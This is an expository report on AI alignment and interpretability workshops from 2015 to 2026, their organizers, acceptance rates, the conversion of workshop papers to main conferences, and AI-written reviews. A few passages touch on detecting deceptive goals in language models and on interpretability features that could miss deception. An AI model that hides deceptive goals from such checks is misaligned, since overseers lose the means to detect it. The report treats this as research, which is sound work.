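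A more accurate probe would be useful, but Fry and colleagues' change doesn't solve the method's main problem, which is that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Suppose a probe gives p = 1 and q = 0 whenever a question mentions a cat, and p = 0 and q = 1 whenever it doesn't. Its answers are perfectly consistent and decisive, so its loss is zero. Sebastian Farquhar, Rohin Shah and others at Google DeepMind proved a general version of this point in the same month as the workshop. A probe might therefore find what a typical internet user would believe, or some other property that the model represents strongly, and the loss alone would not reveal the mistake.

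### Forgetting, and learning group norms

Two of the 2023 papers took different approaches to unlearning, the removal of an ability or a piece of knowledge from a trained model. In *Dissecting Large Language Models*, Nicky Pochinkov and Schoots deleted neurons, choosing them by the ratio of their importance for the unwanted ability to their importance for everything else. For example, if the unwanted ability is writing code, a neuron that scores 6 for code and 2 for other tasks has a ratio of 3, while one that scores 8 for both has a ratio of 1. The method deletes the first neuron and keeps the second, even though the second contributes more to writing code. The method depends on their finding that, for some tasks, certain neurons mattered much more than others.

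In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yuanshun Yao, Xiaojun Xu and Yang Liu made a model forget text by changing its training rather than removing neurons. Ordinary training makes example text more likely. They reversed this for the text the model should forget, and continued ordinary training on other text to preserve its other abilities. Developers need only examples of bad output, which are cheaper to collect than the good answers required for training on human preferences. The paper is about safety, but it came from an industrial research group and isn't written in the style of a forum post.

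*Social Contract AI*, by Jan-Philipp Fränken, Noah Goodman and others, has alignment in its subtitle but isn't forum-style either. It uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. An AI assistant watched simulated players and tried to infer the rule they followed, such as selfishness or altruism. It learned the standard rules accurately but did much less well when the players divided something it hadn't seen before, such as grams of medicine. It also learned more slowly when the players were generous but rude.

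Of these four papers, only the one by Yao and colleagues has a known main-track version, which appeared under the same title at NeurIPS 2024 and counts as a conversion. The NeurIPS deadline was about five months after the workshop, so comments from SoLaR could have helped, although the preprint was already public by October 2023. Neither forum-style paper went beyond the workshop, but both were short and exploratory, and their authors may not have tried.

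### The move to COLM

The third SoLaR met in Montréal on October 10, 2025, alongside COLM, then in its second year. The invited speakers were David Duvenaud, Yulia Tsvetkov and Golnoosh Farnadi (SoLaR, 2025). Duvenaud, an organizer of the 2016 and 2017 NIPS workshops, argued that alignment is not enough because institutions and states may seek power after artificial general intelligence arrives. Tsvetkov spoke on language models that act as agents in health care.

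The organizers have given no public reason for leaving NeurIPS. A rejection by NeurIPS that year can't be the reason, because SoLaR was taking submissions by June 5, a month before NeurIPS announced its choices. COLM's *Call for Workshops* (2025) had set April 14 as the deadline for proposals and May 8 for decisions. But the organizers may have expected a rejection. Competition was increasing, and Salim and colleagues had turned away other strong proposals on language models when they accepted SoLaR for 2024.

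COLM also suited the workshop. Everyone at the conference worked on language models, and its chairs preferred workshops that built new communities or gave junior researchers a chance to present. They planned for only eight to ten workshops, so SoLaR competed with fewer for attention than it would have at NeurIPS, which had 56 in 2024, though COLM is a much smaller conference. The Montréal location was convenient for Krueger, but this may be a coincidence. SCSL's *Workshop on Spurious Correlation and Shortcut Learning* (2025) lists him at the city's university that spring.

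NeurIPS soon had a workshop with a very similar name, ResponsibleFM (2025), short for Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models, which met in Mexico City on November 30. A different team organized it, with Choi as one of four advisers and Bengio among the speakers. Its topics included fairness, safety, privacy and governance, but not alignment by name. The organizers took papers of up to nine pages and allowed only four days between the submission deadline and their decisions, compared with almost four weeks at SoLaR that year.

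There is no known 2026 edition of SoLaR. It is not on the 2026 workshop lists of NeurIPS or ICML, though COLM may have hosted it. Neu and Paquette (2026) explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that the two chairs had room at ICML for 44 of 247 proposals (18%) and grouped similar ones before choosing between them. They accepted separate workshops on pluralistic alignment, technical AI governance, and philosophy and trustworthiness, all subjects that SoLaR had covered in one day.

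## Interpretability and safety workshops at ICML and NeurIPS since 2024

Since 2024, forum researchers have also had a workshop devoted to mechanistic interpretability, which many of them work on. It met at ICML in Vienna on July 27, 2024, at NeurIPS in San Diego on December 7, 2025, and at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD (2026) lists a paper at the Seoul meeting on July 11.

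### A field that grew up online

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the parts of a neural network to work out what it computes. They look for features, which are patterns in the network's activations that correspond to something recognizable, and for circuits, which are connected parts that together carry out a task. For example, the 26 attention heads that Redwood Research traced in GPT-2 small are a circuit.

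One obstacle is that a network seems to store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network has two dimensions and three features, A, B and C, stored as arrows of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees. If only A is active, measuring along A gives 1, and measuring along B or C gives −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If A and B are both active, measuring along either gives only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only if few features are active at once. It also means that a single number in the activations rarely has its own meaning.

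Much of the early interpretability work appeared on websites. Chris Olah and others published in *Distill*, an online journal with interactive diagrams, and later on a site run by Anthropic. A printed conference paper couldn't have shown those diagrams, and researchers at a company didn't need a publication list to keep their jobs. Forum readers wanted to know whether anyone could detect a deceptive goal inside a model, and they were happy to read partial results. Companies and nonprofits still employ many of the field's researchers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was written mostly by people at such organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research.

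The organizers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) complained in their call for papers that industry and academia had separate lines of work with slightly different notation and terms, and they wanted the two groups to meet. Neel Nanda announced the workshop on the Alignment Forum in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) and called it a "lagging indicator" that academics were coming to accept the field. On that view, the subject had become respectable before the workshop was held, whereas the organizers of the 2015 and 2016 workshops were still trying to have their subject taken seriously.

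### The organizers

Seven people organized the first edition. Max Tegmark was a professor at MIT and Mor Geva an assistant professor at Tel Aviv. Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin were doctoral students at Berkeley, Fazl Barez was a research fellow at Oxford, and Atticus Geiger led a small research group. Nanda's title was research engineer at Google DeepMind, though 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, introduces him as the head of the company's mechanistic interpretability team.

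NeurIPS lists twelve organizers for 2025, with Nanda first. The home page of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) identifies only one as a professor, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, who also worked at Google DeepMind. It also lists three doctoral students, a postdoc, the founder of a start-up, and researchers at the nonprofits METR and FAR.AI. The team also included the London director of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

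Counting professors is therefore a poor way to measure seniority here. A team leader at a large AI company may have more influence than most professors over what interpretability researchers do next, even with no say in academic hiring. The 2025 keynote speakers fit this pattern, with Olah from Anthropic, Been Kim from Google DeepMind and Sarah Schwettmann from the nonprofit Transluce.

### Short papers and negative results

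For the first edition, authors could submit four or eight pages. Double-blind reviewers judged originality, technical strength and relevance. The organizers also invited software, datasets, coding tutorials, clear explanations of difficult concepts, position pieces and "rigorous negative results". Negative results matter in this field because a researcher can easily pick the one example that worked. In the call for papers, the organizers asked whether interpretability could beat simpler methods "in a fair fight", and a paper showing that it couldn't would have been in scope.

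In 2024 the organizers refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already published or accepted, but they took work under review elsewhere and papers from other workshops. Forum posts are not peer-reviewed, so writers could submit work they had already posted. However, a reviewer who had read the post would have known who wrote the anonymous paper.

Submissions to the workshop were open from May 12 to May 29, and OpenReview could take two weeks to approve an account for anyone without an institutional email address. An independent researcher who heard about the workshop in the last week of submissions might therefore have missed the deadline.

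Some of the prizes went to work that questioned the field's methods. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which came third, tests whether a circuit preserves the behaviour it is meant to explain, whether the behaviour depends on the circuit, and whether the circuit has any unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed the tests, while those discovered in trained models passed to varying degrees.

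*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, which received an honourable mention, draws on a problem from the philosophy of causation. If two components can each produce an output alone, a test that changes one at a time misses both. Redwood's earlier work on backup heads had suggested this problem.

By 2026 the organizers had relaxed the publication rule and welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted for its main track (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). This suggests that they now saw the workshop as a meeting for the whole field, including people who did not need a first acceptance. It also makes conversions harder to count, because a paper that appears at both the 2026 workshop and ICML may have been accepted for the main track first.

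### From 143 submissions to 801

The workshop accepted 93 of 143 submissions in 2024 (65%), close to SafeAI's overall rate of 62%. Submissions more than doubled with each later edition.

| Edition | Submissions | Days from deadline to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 | 25 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | 31 |
| ICML 2026 | 801 | 35 |

In 2026, the venue in Seoul had room for roughly 200 posters, enough for a quarter of the workshop's submissions. The organizers didn't want to reject good papers for lack of space, so they accepted additional papers as virtual posters.

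The organizers recruited many of their reviewers through open appeals. In August 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked anyone who had written a paper in the field to volunteer as a reviewer, and the organizers published a similar form in 2026. Neither announcement required authors to review in return. In 2026 the chairs rejected 59 submissions before review because their abstracts were incomprehensible or their references were badly fabricated. Even at two reviews each, the remaining 742 papers would need 1,484 reviews, compared with 88 at SafeAI in 2021.

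Part of the growth came from single-author papers, which rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (nearly 200). One person was first author on six submissions. A workshop open to people without a supervisor or laboratory should expect some single-author papers, and they aren't a problem in themselves. But AI tools had also made it possible to produce something that looks like a research paper very quickly.

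The 2026 chairs ran the submissions and reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged at least one passage as likely AI-written in half the reviews, and every passage in 17% of them. Twenty-four papers that appeared largely AI-written had at least one review that seemed human and one that seemed AI-written. The seemingly AI-written reviews scored these papers 1.38 points higher on average.

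Pangram assesses only style, so some of those reviewers may have read the paper carefully and asked a chatbot to tidy their comments. The difference in scores makes that less likely as a general explanation. The top papers did better, with few or no flagged passages in more than 90% of those chosen as spotlights. An author whose paper ranked in the middle had less reason to trust the verdict. Forum writers had submitted to workshops partly so that specialists would read their work carefully, but in 2026 some of them probably received a chatbot's opinion instead.

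### Sparse autoencoders, from the forum to NeurIPS

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum about a possible way to undo superposition. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many candidate features, of which only a few may be active at once. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

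f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

where f holds the strength of each feature, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. W, b, D and c are numbers learned in training, which minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalizes using many features. In the example with three arrows, a good autoencoder would learn A, B and C as separate features even though the network has only two dimensions.

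Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, by Adam Karvonen, Benjamin Wright, Can Rager and others, avoids this problem by using models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The board position is known at every move, so the researchers could check whether a feature was active when, for example, a knight was on a particular square.

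They scored each feature on precision (how often it was right when active) and recall (the share of relevant positions in which it was active). Suppose a feature is active in 100 positions, 95 of which have a knight on a given square, and the knight is there in 190 positions overall. The feature has 95% precision and 50% recall, for a combined score (F1) of about 0.66. The autoencoders recovered many facts about the board but did worse than simple classifiers trained with the right answers.

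The group also changed the penalty. The usual penalty adds up the strengths of the features, so one feature at strength 2 is penalized as much as two features at strength 1. If the penalty adds up the square roots of the strengths instead, it is 1.41 for the single feature and 2 for the pair, which pushes the autoencoder to use fewer features. Penalties of this kind make training harder, so the group began with the usual one and changed it gradually.

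The paper won an honourable mention at the 2024 workshop and appeared in the main track of NeurIPS that December. It is a forum-style paper and a conversion, but the dates leave little room for the workshop to have helped:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Sharkey and colleagues post the method on the Alignment Forum |
| May 22, 2024 | NeurIPS deadline for full papers |
| May 29, 2024 | Workshop deadline |
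| June 23, 2024 | Workshop decisions |
| July 27, 2024 | Workshop in Vienna |
| December 2024 | NeurIPS main conference |

The group submitted the paper to NeurIPS a month before the workshop's reviewers reached their decisions, so the workshop comments can't have shaped that submission. They could still have helped the group answer the NeurIPS reviewers in August or improve the final version. The group also had academic support from a co-author, David Bau, a Northeastern University professor who gave the workshop's opening talk.

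### Two ICML workshops with a wider remit

The Workshop on the Next Generation of AI Safety met at the same ICML, a day before the interpretability workshop. Most of its organizers worked at companies, including Ian Kivlichan, Shibani Santurkar, Alex Beutel and Aleksander Madry at OpenAI and others at Google, Meta and Cohere. Tatsunori Hashimoto was a professor at Stanford. The organizers were interested in the risks of systems that developers were about to release, such as agents that act on a user's behalf and models that handle images and sound. Forum researchers could submit work on dangerous capabilities, but the agenda centered on products.

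A workshop on Technical AI Governance followed at ICML in Vancouver in July 2025. It covered technical work that helps governments and companies set and enforce rules for AI, such as ways to check what a data centre has been used for. The organizers included Ben Bucknall, Barez from the interpretability workshop, and Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who had led a long survey of open problems in the subject with Bucknall. Bucknall had a poster at SafeAI in 2022, and counting published papers would miss his progress from there to organizing a workshop.

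Neither team seems to have published how many papers it received, so their selectivity cannot be compared with the interpretability workshop's 65%. Neu and Paquette's list of 2026 workshops includes Technical AI Governance Research but no general safety workshop.

The same list includes the third edition of the Mechanistic Interpretability workshop. The chairs first shortlisted about 70 proposals that they thought would all make great workshops, then had to drop about 26. For topics with a previous edition, they decided case by case whether to give a new group a chance instead, so even a popular series can't count on a place each year.

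### Counting the 2026 workshops

NeurIPS will hold its 102 workshops for 2026 from December 11 to 13. A simple way to count those on safety, alignment or interpretability is to include every title with a word that begins with "safe", "align" or "interpret". Eight titles qualify (8%):

- Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems
- Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond
- Interpreting Agent Behavior
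- XAI4Science, on interpretable models for scientific discovery
- Interpretability as a Science
- PALM, on personalized and aligned memory for AI systems
- Interpretability for Discovery
- Child Safety in AI

By the same rule, 4 of the 56 workshops that Salim and colleagues accepted for NeurIPS 2024 qualify (7%), as do 4 of the 44 at ICML 2026 (9%). The number at NeurIPS doubled in two years, but only because the conference accepted nearly twice as many workshops overall.

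This rule is crude. It includes two workshops that have little to do with forum research, one on protecting children and one on chatbots' memory. It also leaves out Who Verifies the Agents? and Foundations of Language Model Security, which could both interest an alignment researcher. Also counting titles with words that begin with "trust" or "secur" raises the total to 14 of 102 (14%), but one of the additions is about quantum computing.

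Half of the eight workshops are about interpretability. None has "mechanistic" in its title, though Interpretability as a Science, on rigorous foundations for understanding language models, would probably take many of the same papers as the mechanistic interpretability workshop. At NeurIPS 2025, that workshop had already run on the same day as CogInterp, a workshop on applying ideas from cognitive science to neural networks. An author with an interpretability result now has to choose between several workshops, while there was only one for a paper on corrigibility in 2015.

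### Is a separate way in still needed?

Interpretability papers can now reach a main conference without going through a workshop first. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) reports that a paper by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak on a fast interpretability method became a main-track spotlight, a distinction given to the top 2.2% of 23,918 submissions. A personal reading list titled *NeurIPS 2026 Interpretability Papers*, which actually covers the 2025 conference, includes several papers on methods popular on the forum.

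One of them, *A is for Absorption*, by David Chanin and others, shows how a sparse autoencoder can mislead people. Suppose the word "short" activates two features at strength 1, one for words beginning with S and one for the word itself. The sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations, is then 2. If the two features point in perpendicular directions, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty to 1.41 by replacing them with one combined feature at that strength. The feature for words beginning with S then doesn't activate on "short", although it does on most other words beginning with S. A feature that seemed to detect deception could have similar gaps.

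The preprint came out in September 2024, and the NeurIPS deadline was in May 2025. The mechanistic interpretability workshop didn't meet between those dates, so the paper can't have appeared there before it was submitted to the main track.

An earlier example comes from computational linguistics, where the first BlackboxNLP workshop, on interpreting neural networks that process language, took place in November 2018 (Wiegreffe, 2024). A main conference in the field opened its own track for the subject in July 2020, and the workshop still held its ninth edition in Budapest this October (BlackboxNLP, 2026). It would have had little reason to continue past its second or third edition if its only purpose had been access to a main track.

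People also come to meet each other and argue, and fewer of the academics would be there if the argument took place on a forum. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno write in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the 2025 workshop. They planned the 2026 programme around a dispute between ambitious researchers, who want to understand thoroughly how networks work, and pragmatic ones, who accept any method that helps with a practical problem. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", the simple classifiers that the ambitious side had hoped to improve on.

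Workshops are also still useful for work that main tracks handle badly. A four-page negative result or a tutorial has little chance against thousands of full-length papers. Technical governance has few established reviewers and no agreed methods, which is roughly where interpretability was a few years ago. For a finished interpretability experiment, the main-track deadline now matters more than the workshop's, and Karvonen's group already met the main-track deadline first in 2024.

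## How many workshop papers reached main conferences

Of 27 papers from these workshops with some link to alignment, eight (30%) later appeared at a reviewed conference or in a journal. Three more (11%) led to follow-up papers with new results. The other 16 (59%) have no known later publication.

| Paper | Workshop | Year | Later venue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | AAAI ethics | 2015 | None known | Neither |
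| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | AAAI ethics | 2017 | IJCAI 2017 | Conversion |
| Carey | SafeML | 2019 | None known | Neither |
| Kosoy | SafeML | 2019 | None known | Neither |
| Krueger and colleagues | SafeML | 2019 | Retitled preprint | Neither |
| Kenton and colleagues | SafeML | 2019 | Longer preprint | Neither |
| Clark and Hadfield | SafeML | 2019 | *Jurimetrics*, 2026 | Conversion |
| Turner and colleagues | AISafety | 2019 | AI, Ethics, and Society 2020 | Conversion |
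| Krakovna and colleagues | AISafety | 2019 | NeurIPS 2020 | Successor |
| Everitt and colleagues | AISafety | 2019 | AAAI 2021 | Successor |
| Mancuso and colleagues | AISafety | 2019 | None known | Neither |
| Majha and colleagues | AISafety | 2019 | None known | Neither |
| Bussmann and colleagues | AISafety | 2019 | None known | Neither |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer | AISafety | 2020 | *The Philosophical Quarterly* | Conversion |
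| Tětek and colleagues | SafeAI | 2021 | None known | Neither |
| Lindner and colleagues | SafeAI | 2021 | None known | Neither |
| Leech and colleagues | SafeAI | 2021 | None known | Neither |
| Barnett and colleagues | SafeAI | 2023 | Follow-up work, 2023 | Successor |
| Griffin and colleagues | ML Safety | 2022 | None known | Neither |
| Skalse and Abate | ML Safety | 2022 | Uncertainty in AI 2023 | Conversion |
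| Wang and colleagues | ML Safety | 2022 | ICLR 2023 | Conversion |
| Parrish and colleagues | ML Safety | 2022 | None known | Neither |
| Fry and colleagues | SoLaR | 2023 | None known | Neither |
| Pochinkov and Schoots | SoLaR | 2023 | None known | Neither |
| Yao and colleagues | SoLaR | 2023 | NeurIPS 2024 | Conversion |
| Fränken and colleagues | SoLaR | 2023 | None known | Neither |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Mechanistic Interpretability | 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | Conversion |

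Only four of the 27 papers (15%) reached the main track of one of the five large conferences. The other four that converted appeared at two smaller conferences and in two journals. Turner's paper also had a successor but counts once. Three of the 27 papers, by Clark and Hadfield, Yao and colleagues, and Fränken and colleagues, are not forum-style. Without them, the conversion rate is six of 24 (25%).

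These papers are not a random sample. They stand out for their link to alignment, and a few for a prize or later success. They leave out all safety engineering work, including *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), which was presented at the ML Safety workshop and drew on interviews with 30 practitioners.

However, the six forum-style papers at AISafety in 2019 and the five long-term safety papers at SafeML are complete groups. Two of these 11 papers converted (18%), compared with six of the other 16 (38%). Neither of the two from the complete groups reached one of the five large conferences. The 18% figure is probably closer to the true rate for the early workshops, but it could still be too low, because a paper that changed its title and some of its authors is easy to miss.

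### What other studies have counted

No one seems to have tracked what became of a whole set of machine learning workshop papers. The closest study is from a neighbouring field. *Tracking the follow-up of work in progress papers* (Mubin, Arsalan and Al Mahmud, 2017) covers 546 short papers from the 2010 and 2011 meetings of CHI and HRI, conferences on how people interact with computers and robots. Both conferences invite reports of unfinished work and present them as posters. CHI accepted about 40% of these reports, compared with about 20% of full papers.

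They searched for later papers that cited each report and shared at least one author with it, and found none for 243 of the 546 reports (45%). They then read the citing papers for a sample of 74 reports and judged 60 of the 131 citations (46%) to be real extensions of the original work. Nearly all the rest only mentioned it as background. Only 35 of the citations to the 384 CHI reports came from CHI's full-paper track, so at most 9% of those reports had a follow-up there that cited them.

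Citations miss some follow-ups. Mubin and colleagues searched the publication lists of people whose reports had no such citations and found possible extensions for 21 of 75 (28%). They also note that an earlier study found much the same follow-up rate for full computer science papers, so work in progress may be no more likely to be abandoned than finished work. Many of the authors were probably students who graduated and moved on.

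We know more about papers that main tracks rejected. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that a search by title and contact author found 680 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014, including 427 (34% of all the rejected papers) that other venues had published. AAAI published 72, partly because its deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions, and later NeurIPS conferences published 15. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports worse outcomes for ICLR. Of 24,900 rejected submissions, 71.2% never reappeared as a preprint or in any indexed venue, and only 280 (1.1%) got into a later ICLR.

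An alignment paper from a workshop was thus about as likely to be published later (30%) as a paper that NeurIPS had rejected (34%). The comparison is loose, since the NeurIPS authors had all written a full paper and wanted to publish it, whereas some workshop authors didn't want to write or publish one. Even so, it shows that a 30% conversion rate is not unusual.

ICLR once sent papers in the opposite direction, from the main track to a workshop track. Of the 490 papers submitted to the conference in 2017, it accepted 198 and moved 47 to the workshop track, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2017 Venue Overview*. The next year it moved 90 of 1,013, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview*. In 2018 the workshop track also took new three-page abstracts, after what ICLR (2018) called a "light" single-blind review, and let authors publish the work elsewhere. If any of the 137 moved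 papers later reached a main track, it was on at least the second attempt. Nobody seems to have published how many were accepted.

### Overlapping deadlines

Conversion does not show that a workshop helped, and sometimes the dates rule it out. The ML Safety Newsletter announced a September 30, 2022 deadline for the ML Safety workshop, within days of the ICLR 2023 deadline. Anyone with a finished paper could send it to both in the same week, and ICLR's reviewers would then read a version written before the workshop's reviewers had seen it. That was the case for Wang's paper on circuits, and for Karvonen's at NeurIPS, so in at least two of the eight conversions, workshop comments can't have shaped the main-track submission. They might have shaped the other six, but there is little evidence that they did.

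In *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted*, McAllister and Gal (2023) suggested a deadline of September 29 for that year's workshops, a week after the main conference announced its decisions, partly "to attract conference rejections too". A rejected paper submitted to a workshop already has a full set of main-track reviews. If the next conference accepts it, that is partly due to those reviews and may not be due to the workshop's reviews at all.

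The workshop's reviewers also may not raise the objections that main-track reviewers will. McAllister and Gal describe reviewing as optional and say that workshops generally accept 50–90% of submissions. They advise organizers to consider ignoring a negative review of a novel, relevant paper if the reviewer complains only about weak experiments or missing comparisons. That is sensible for a workshop, but main-track reviewers complain about these same problems. An author could leave with a good discussion of the idea and no warning about the weaknesses most likely to get the paper rejected from a main conference.

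Machine learning researcher Matthew Jagielski's *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?* gives three common reasons for a paper to be at a workshop. The most common is to get early feedback on work that will become a full conference paper. Other authors stop at the workshop because they've lost interest, someone has overtaken them or the main track keeps rejecting the paper. Still others present a shortened version of a paper a conference has already accepted, to reach a particular audience. The workshop could help a paper reach a main conference only in the first case, which a list of titles and venues doesn't distinguish from the third.

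### Better papers, better-known authors, more attempts

Even when the timing allows it, workshop papers might reach main conferences because they were good to begin with. Suppose a workshop receives 50 strong papers and 50 weak ones. Strong papers have a 40% chance of reaching a main track and weak ones a 10% chance, whether or not the workshop accepts them. If it accepts 40 of the strong papers and 20 of the weak ones, 18 of those 60 will reach a main track (30%), compared with seven of the 40 it rejected (17.5%). The workshop appears to raise a paper's chances by more than two-thirds, but the difference comes entirely from its accepting more of the strong papers.

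The authors' experience could have a similar effect. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports that 80% of accepted ICLR papers had an author who had published there before or was on a list of top computer scientists, compared with 60% of rejected papers. If ICLR accepted 30% of submissions, that would be 36% of papers with such an author and 18% of the rest. Experienced people may write better papers, choose problems that reviewers recognize, or know how to answer a hostile review. Seven of the eight conversions in the table had a faculty member among the authors, and the eighth came from an industrial research group. But having a faculty co-author isn't enough, since Griffin's and Parrish's papers also had them and went no further than the workshop.

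Whether a paper reaches a main conference also depends on how many times its author submits it. If each submission has an independent 25% chance, roughly the NeurIPS acceptance rate in 2025, an author who submits once succeeds 25% of the time and one who submits up to three times succeeds 58% of the time. A doctoral student who needs publications will probably resubmit, but an independent researcher who has already discussed the idea on the Alignment Forum may not. Main-track decisions are also getting noisier. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports simulations in which ICLR rejected one in eight papers of top-tenth quality in 2023 and one in four in 2027. So the 16 papers that went no further weren't necessarily worse than the eight that reached a main conference.

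*Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) found that papers online for more than three months before the ICLR deadline had higher scores and acceptance rates than newer ones in each of four years, probably because many had been rejected before and then revised. Workshop papers have often been public for months before their authors submit them to a main track, so comparing them with new papers would credit the workshop with improvements that came from ordinary revision.

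A fairer test would compare papers that a workshop narrowly accepted with papers it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar in quality and in their authors' experience, and earlier publications could be used to check the latter. The study would have to exclude papers already under review at a main track, then follow both groups for about three years, even if the papers' titles changed. Better still, organizers could choose among the borderline papers by lottery. If they sent reviews to everyone, a difference between the groups would reflect the effect of the meeting itself, and a separate comparison could test the effect of the reviews.

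Such a study would need about 290 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in conversion from 20% to 30% at the usual significance level. SafeAI received only 223 submissions in five years. The interpretability workshop received 801 in 2026, but most of those wouldn't have been borderline, so several workshops would have to pool their records.

An easier test would use ICLR's old workshop invitations, because ICLR's reviews are public. Someone could match the 137 invited papers with rejected papers that had the same scores and see which group did better later. The match wouldn't be perfect, because novelty influenced which papers received invitations in 2018. The results also might not apply to safety workshops, which have more specialists than a general workshop track.

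### Routes around the workshops

Alignment researchers can now skip workshops. They can submit to an ordinary main track, as many interpretability researchers do, but the most direct option is AAAI's special track on AI alignment. Submissions for the 2025 conference were due on August 15, 2024. The track's proceedings fill 586 pages (AAAI, 2025), enough for about 60 papers at the following year's average length.

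dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) lists 106 papers in the alignment track. Judging by titles and authors, about ten (9%) are forum-style. Gabriel Recchia and others have two papers on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, and Henrik Marklund and others have one on agents that treat means as ends. Robert Kirk, one of SoLaR's organizers, co-wrote a paper on attacking the safeguards around language models. The track also includes work on diagnosing melanoma and grading Chinese essays, so AAAI evidently interprets "alignment" broadly. The forum-style share is lower than at any workshop with a comparable count except SafeAI in 2023.

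Review in this track takes longer than at a workshop. According to AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*, full papers were due by August 1, 2025, and authors whose papers weren't rejected in a first round in September could respond to reviewers in October. Final decisions came on November 8, 14 weeks after the deadline, while SafeAI's committee had 18 days. AAAI doesn't seem to have published how many papers the track received, but its main technical track drew nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026. About 23,000 of them went to reviewers, almost twice as many as the year before (AAAI, 2026).

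Position paper tracks suit a different kind of forum writing, because a position paper argues for what researchers should do and doesn't have to report a new result. ICML introduced such a track in 2024, and in its 2026 call it told reviewers to judge these papers mainly on whether the position is compelling. One safety paper, *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work*, by Sanchaita Hazra and others, was selected for a talk in 2025, according to dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), though its concern with jobs is not typical of the forums.

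NeurIPS followed with its own position paper track in 2025, which was much harder to get into. Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, counted 657 submissions. After withdrawals and initial checks, 496 remained, and the chairs accepted 40 of them (8%), a third of the main track's rate that year. The chairs had wanted to give a small number of papers more attention, but NeurIPS (2025) conceded that authors found this exclusive. Authors also couldn't reply to their reviewers. About 35% of reviewers didn't respond, and decisions came so late that some authors missed the deadline to resubmit elsewhere, as NeurIPS (2026) acknowledged. It promised to bring back discussion with reviewers and move closer to the other tracks' acceptance rates.

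The 2026 track required people to write their own papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing. The chairs checked all 969 submissions with Pangram, the detector that the interpretability workshop also used. They rejected 178 (18.4%) without review and said they would reject another 123 (12.7%) unless their authors proved that they had done the writing, NeurIPS (2026) reported. A forum writer who drafts with a chatbot could therefore have a well-argued paper rejected before anyone reviews it.

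### Is academic publication worth the effort?

Some forum researchers doubt that they should try to publish at conferences at all. David Krueger, an organizer of SoLaR and the 2017 NIPS workshop, argued in the 2023 forum post *Publish or Perish* that they should. Krueger recalled telling researchers outside universities to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning venues. They replied that it was a lot of work, they didn't know how, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger answered that people they had never met might have valuable expertise, and that machine learning researchers were taking safety more seriously as AI improved. Krueger also suggested that if nobody had the time or motivation, funders could make grants conditional on publication. A commenter asked what a dozen more people working on those terms would add to the thousands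 who already do. The reply was that funders weren't paying those thousands for the right kind of work.

Krueger also suggested, "cynically", that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone interested in the subject has to talk to them and nobody more skilled makes their work obsolete. One commenter objected that outsiders only have to follow a link to the Alignment Forum. Another thought the real reason was the one people gave, that formatting work for academics took more effort than it was worth. Krueger replied that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, but that incentives can affect people who don't notice them.

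Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, made the most detailed case against a general rule. Byrnes wrote that academics already exaggerate their results and chase fashions to build a publication record. For some projects, Byrnes thought, aiming for a conference would halve the time left for solving problems and explaining the results to other safety researchers or, worse, change which problems people chose. A blog post without forum jargon could reach machine learning researchers just as well and take far less time.

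David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, answered that Byrnes was weighing the wrong drawbacks and benefits. The author does the work of publishing, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors will publish less than they should even if each judges their own interests correctly. Manheim also doubted that all the time saved went into real progress. Researchers can easily believe they've advanced a field when a reviewer would quickly show that the work is incomplete or already done. Clearer forum posts would help both audiences and make an academic version easier to write.

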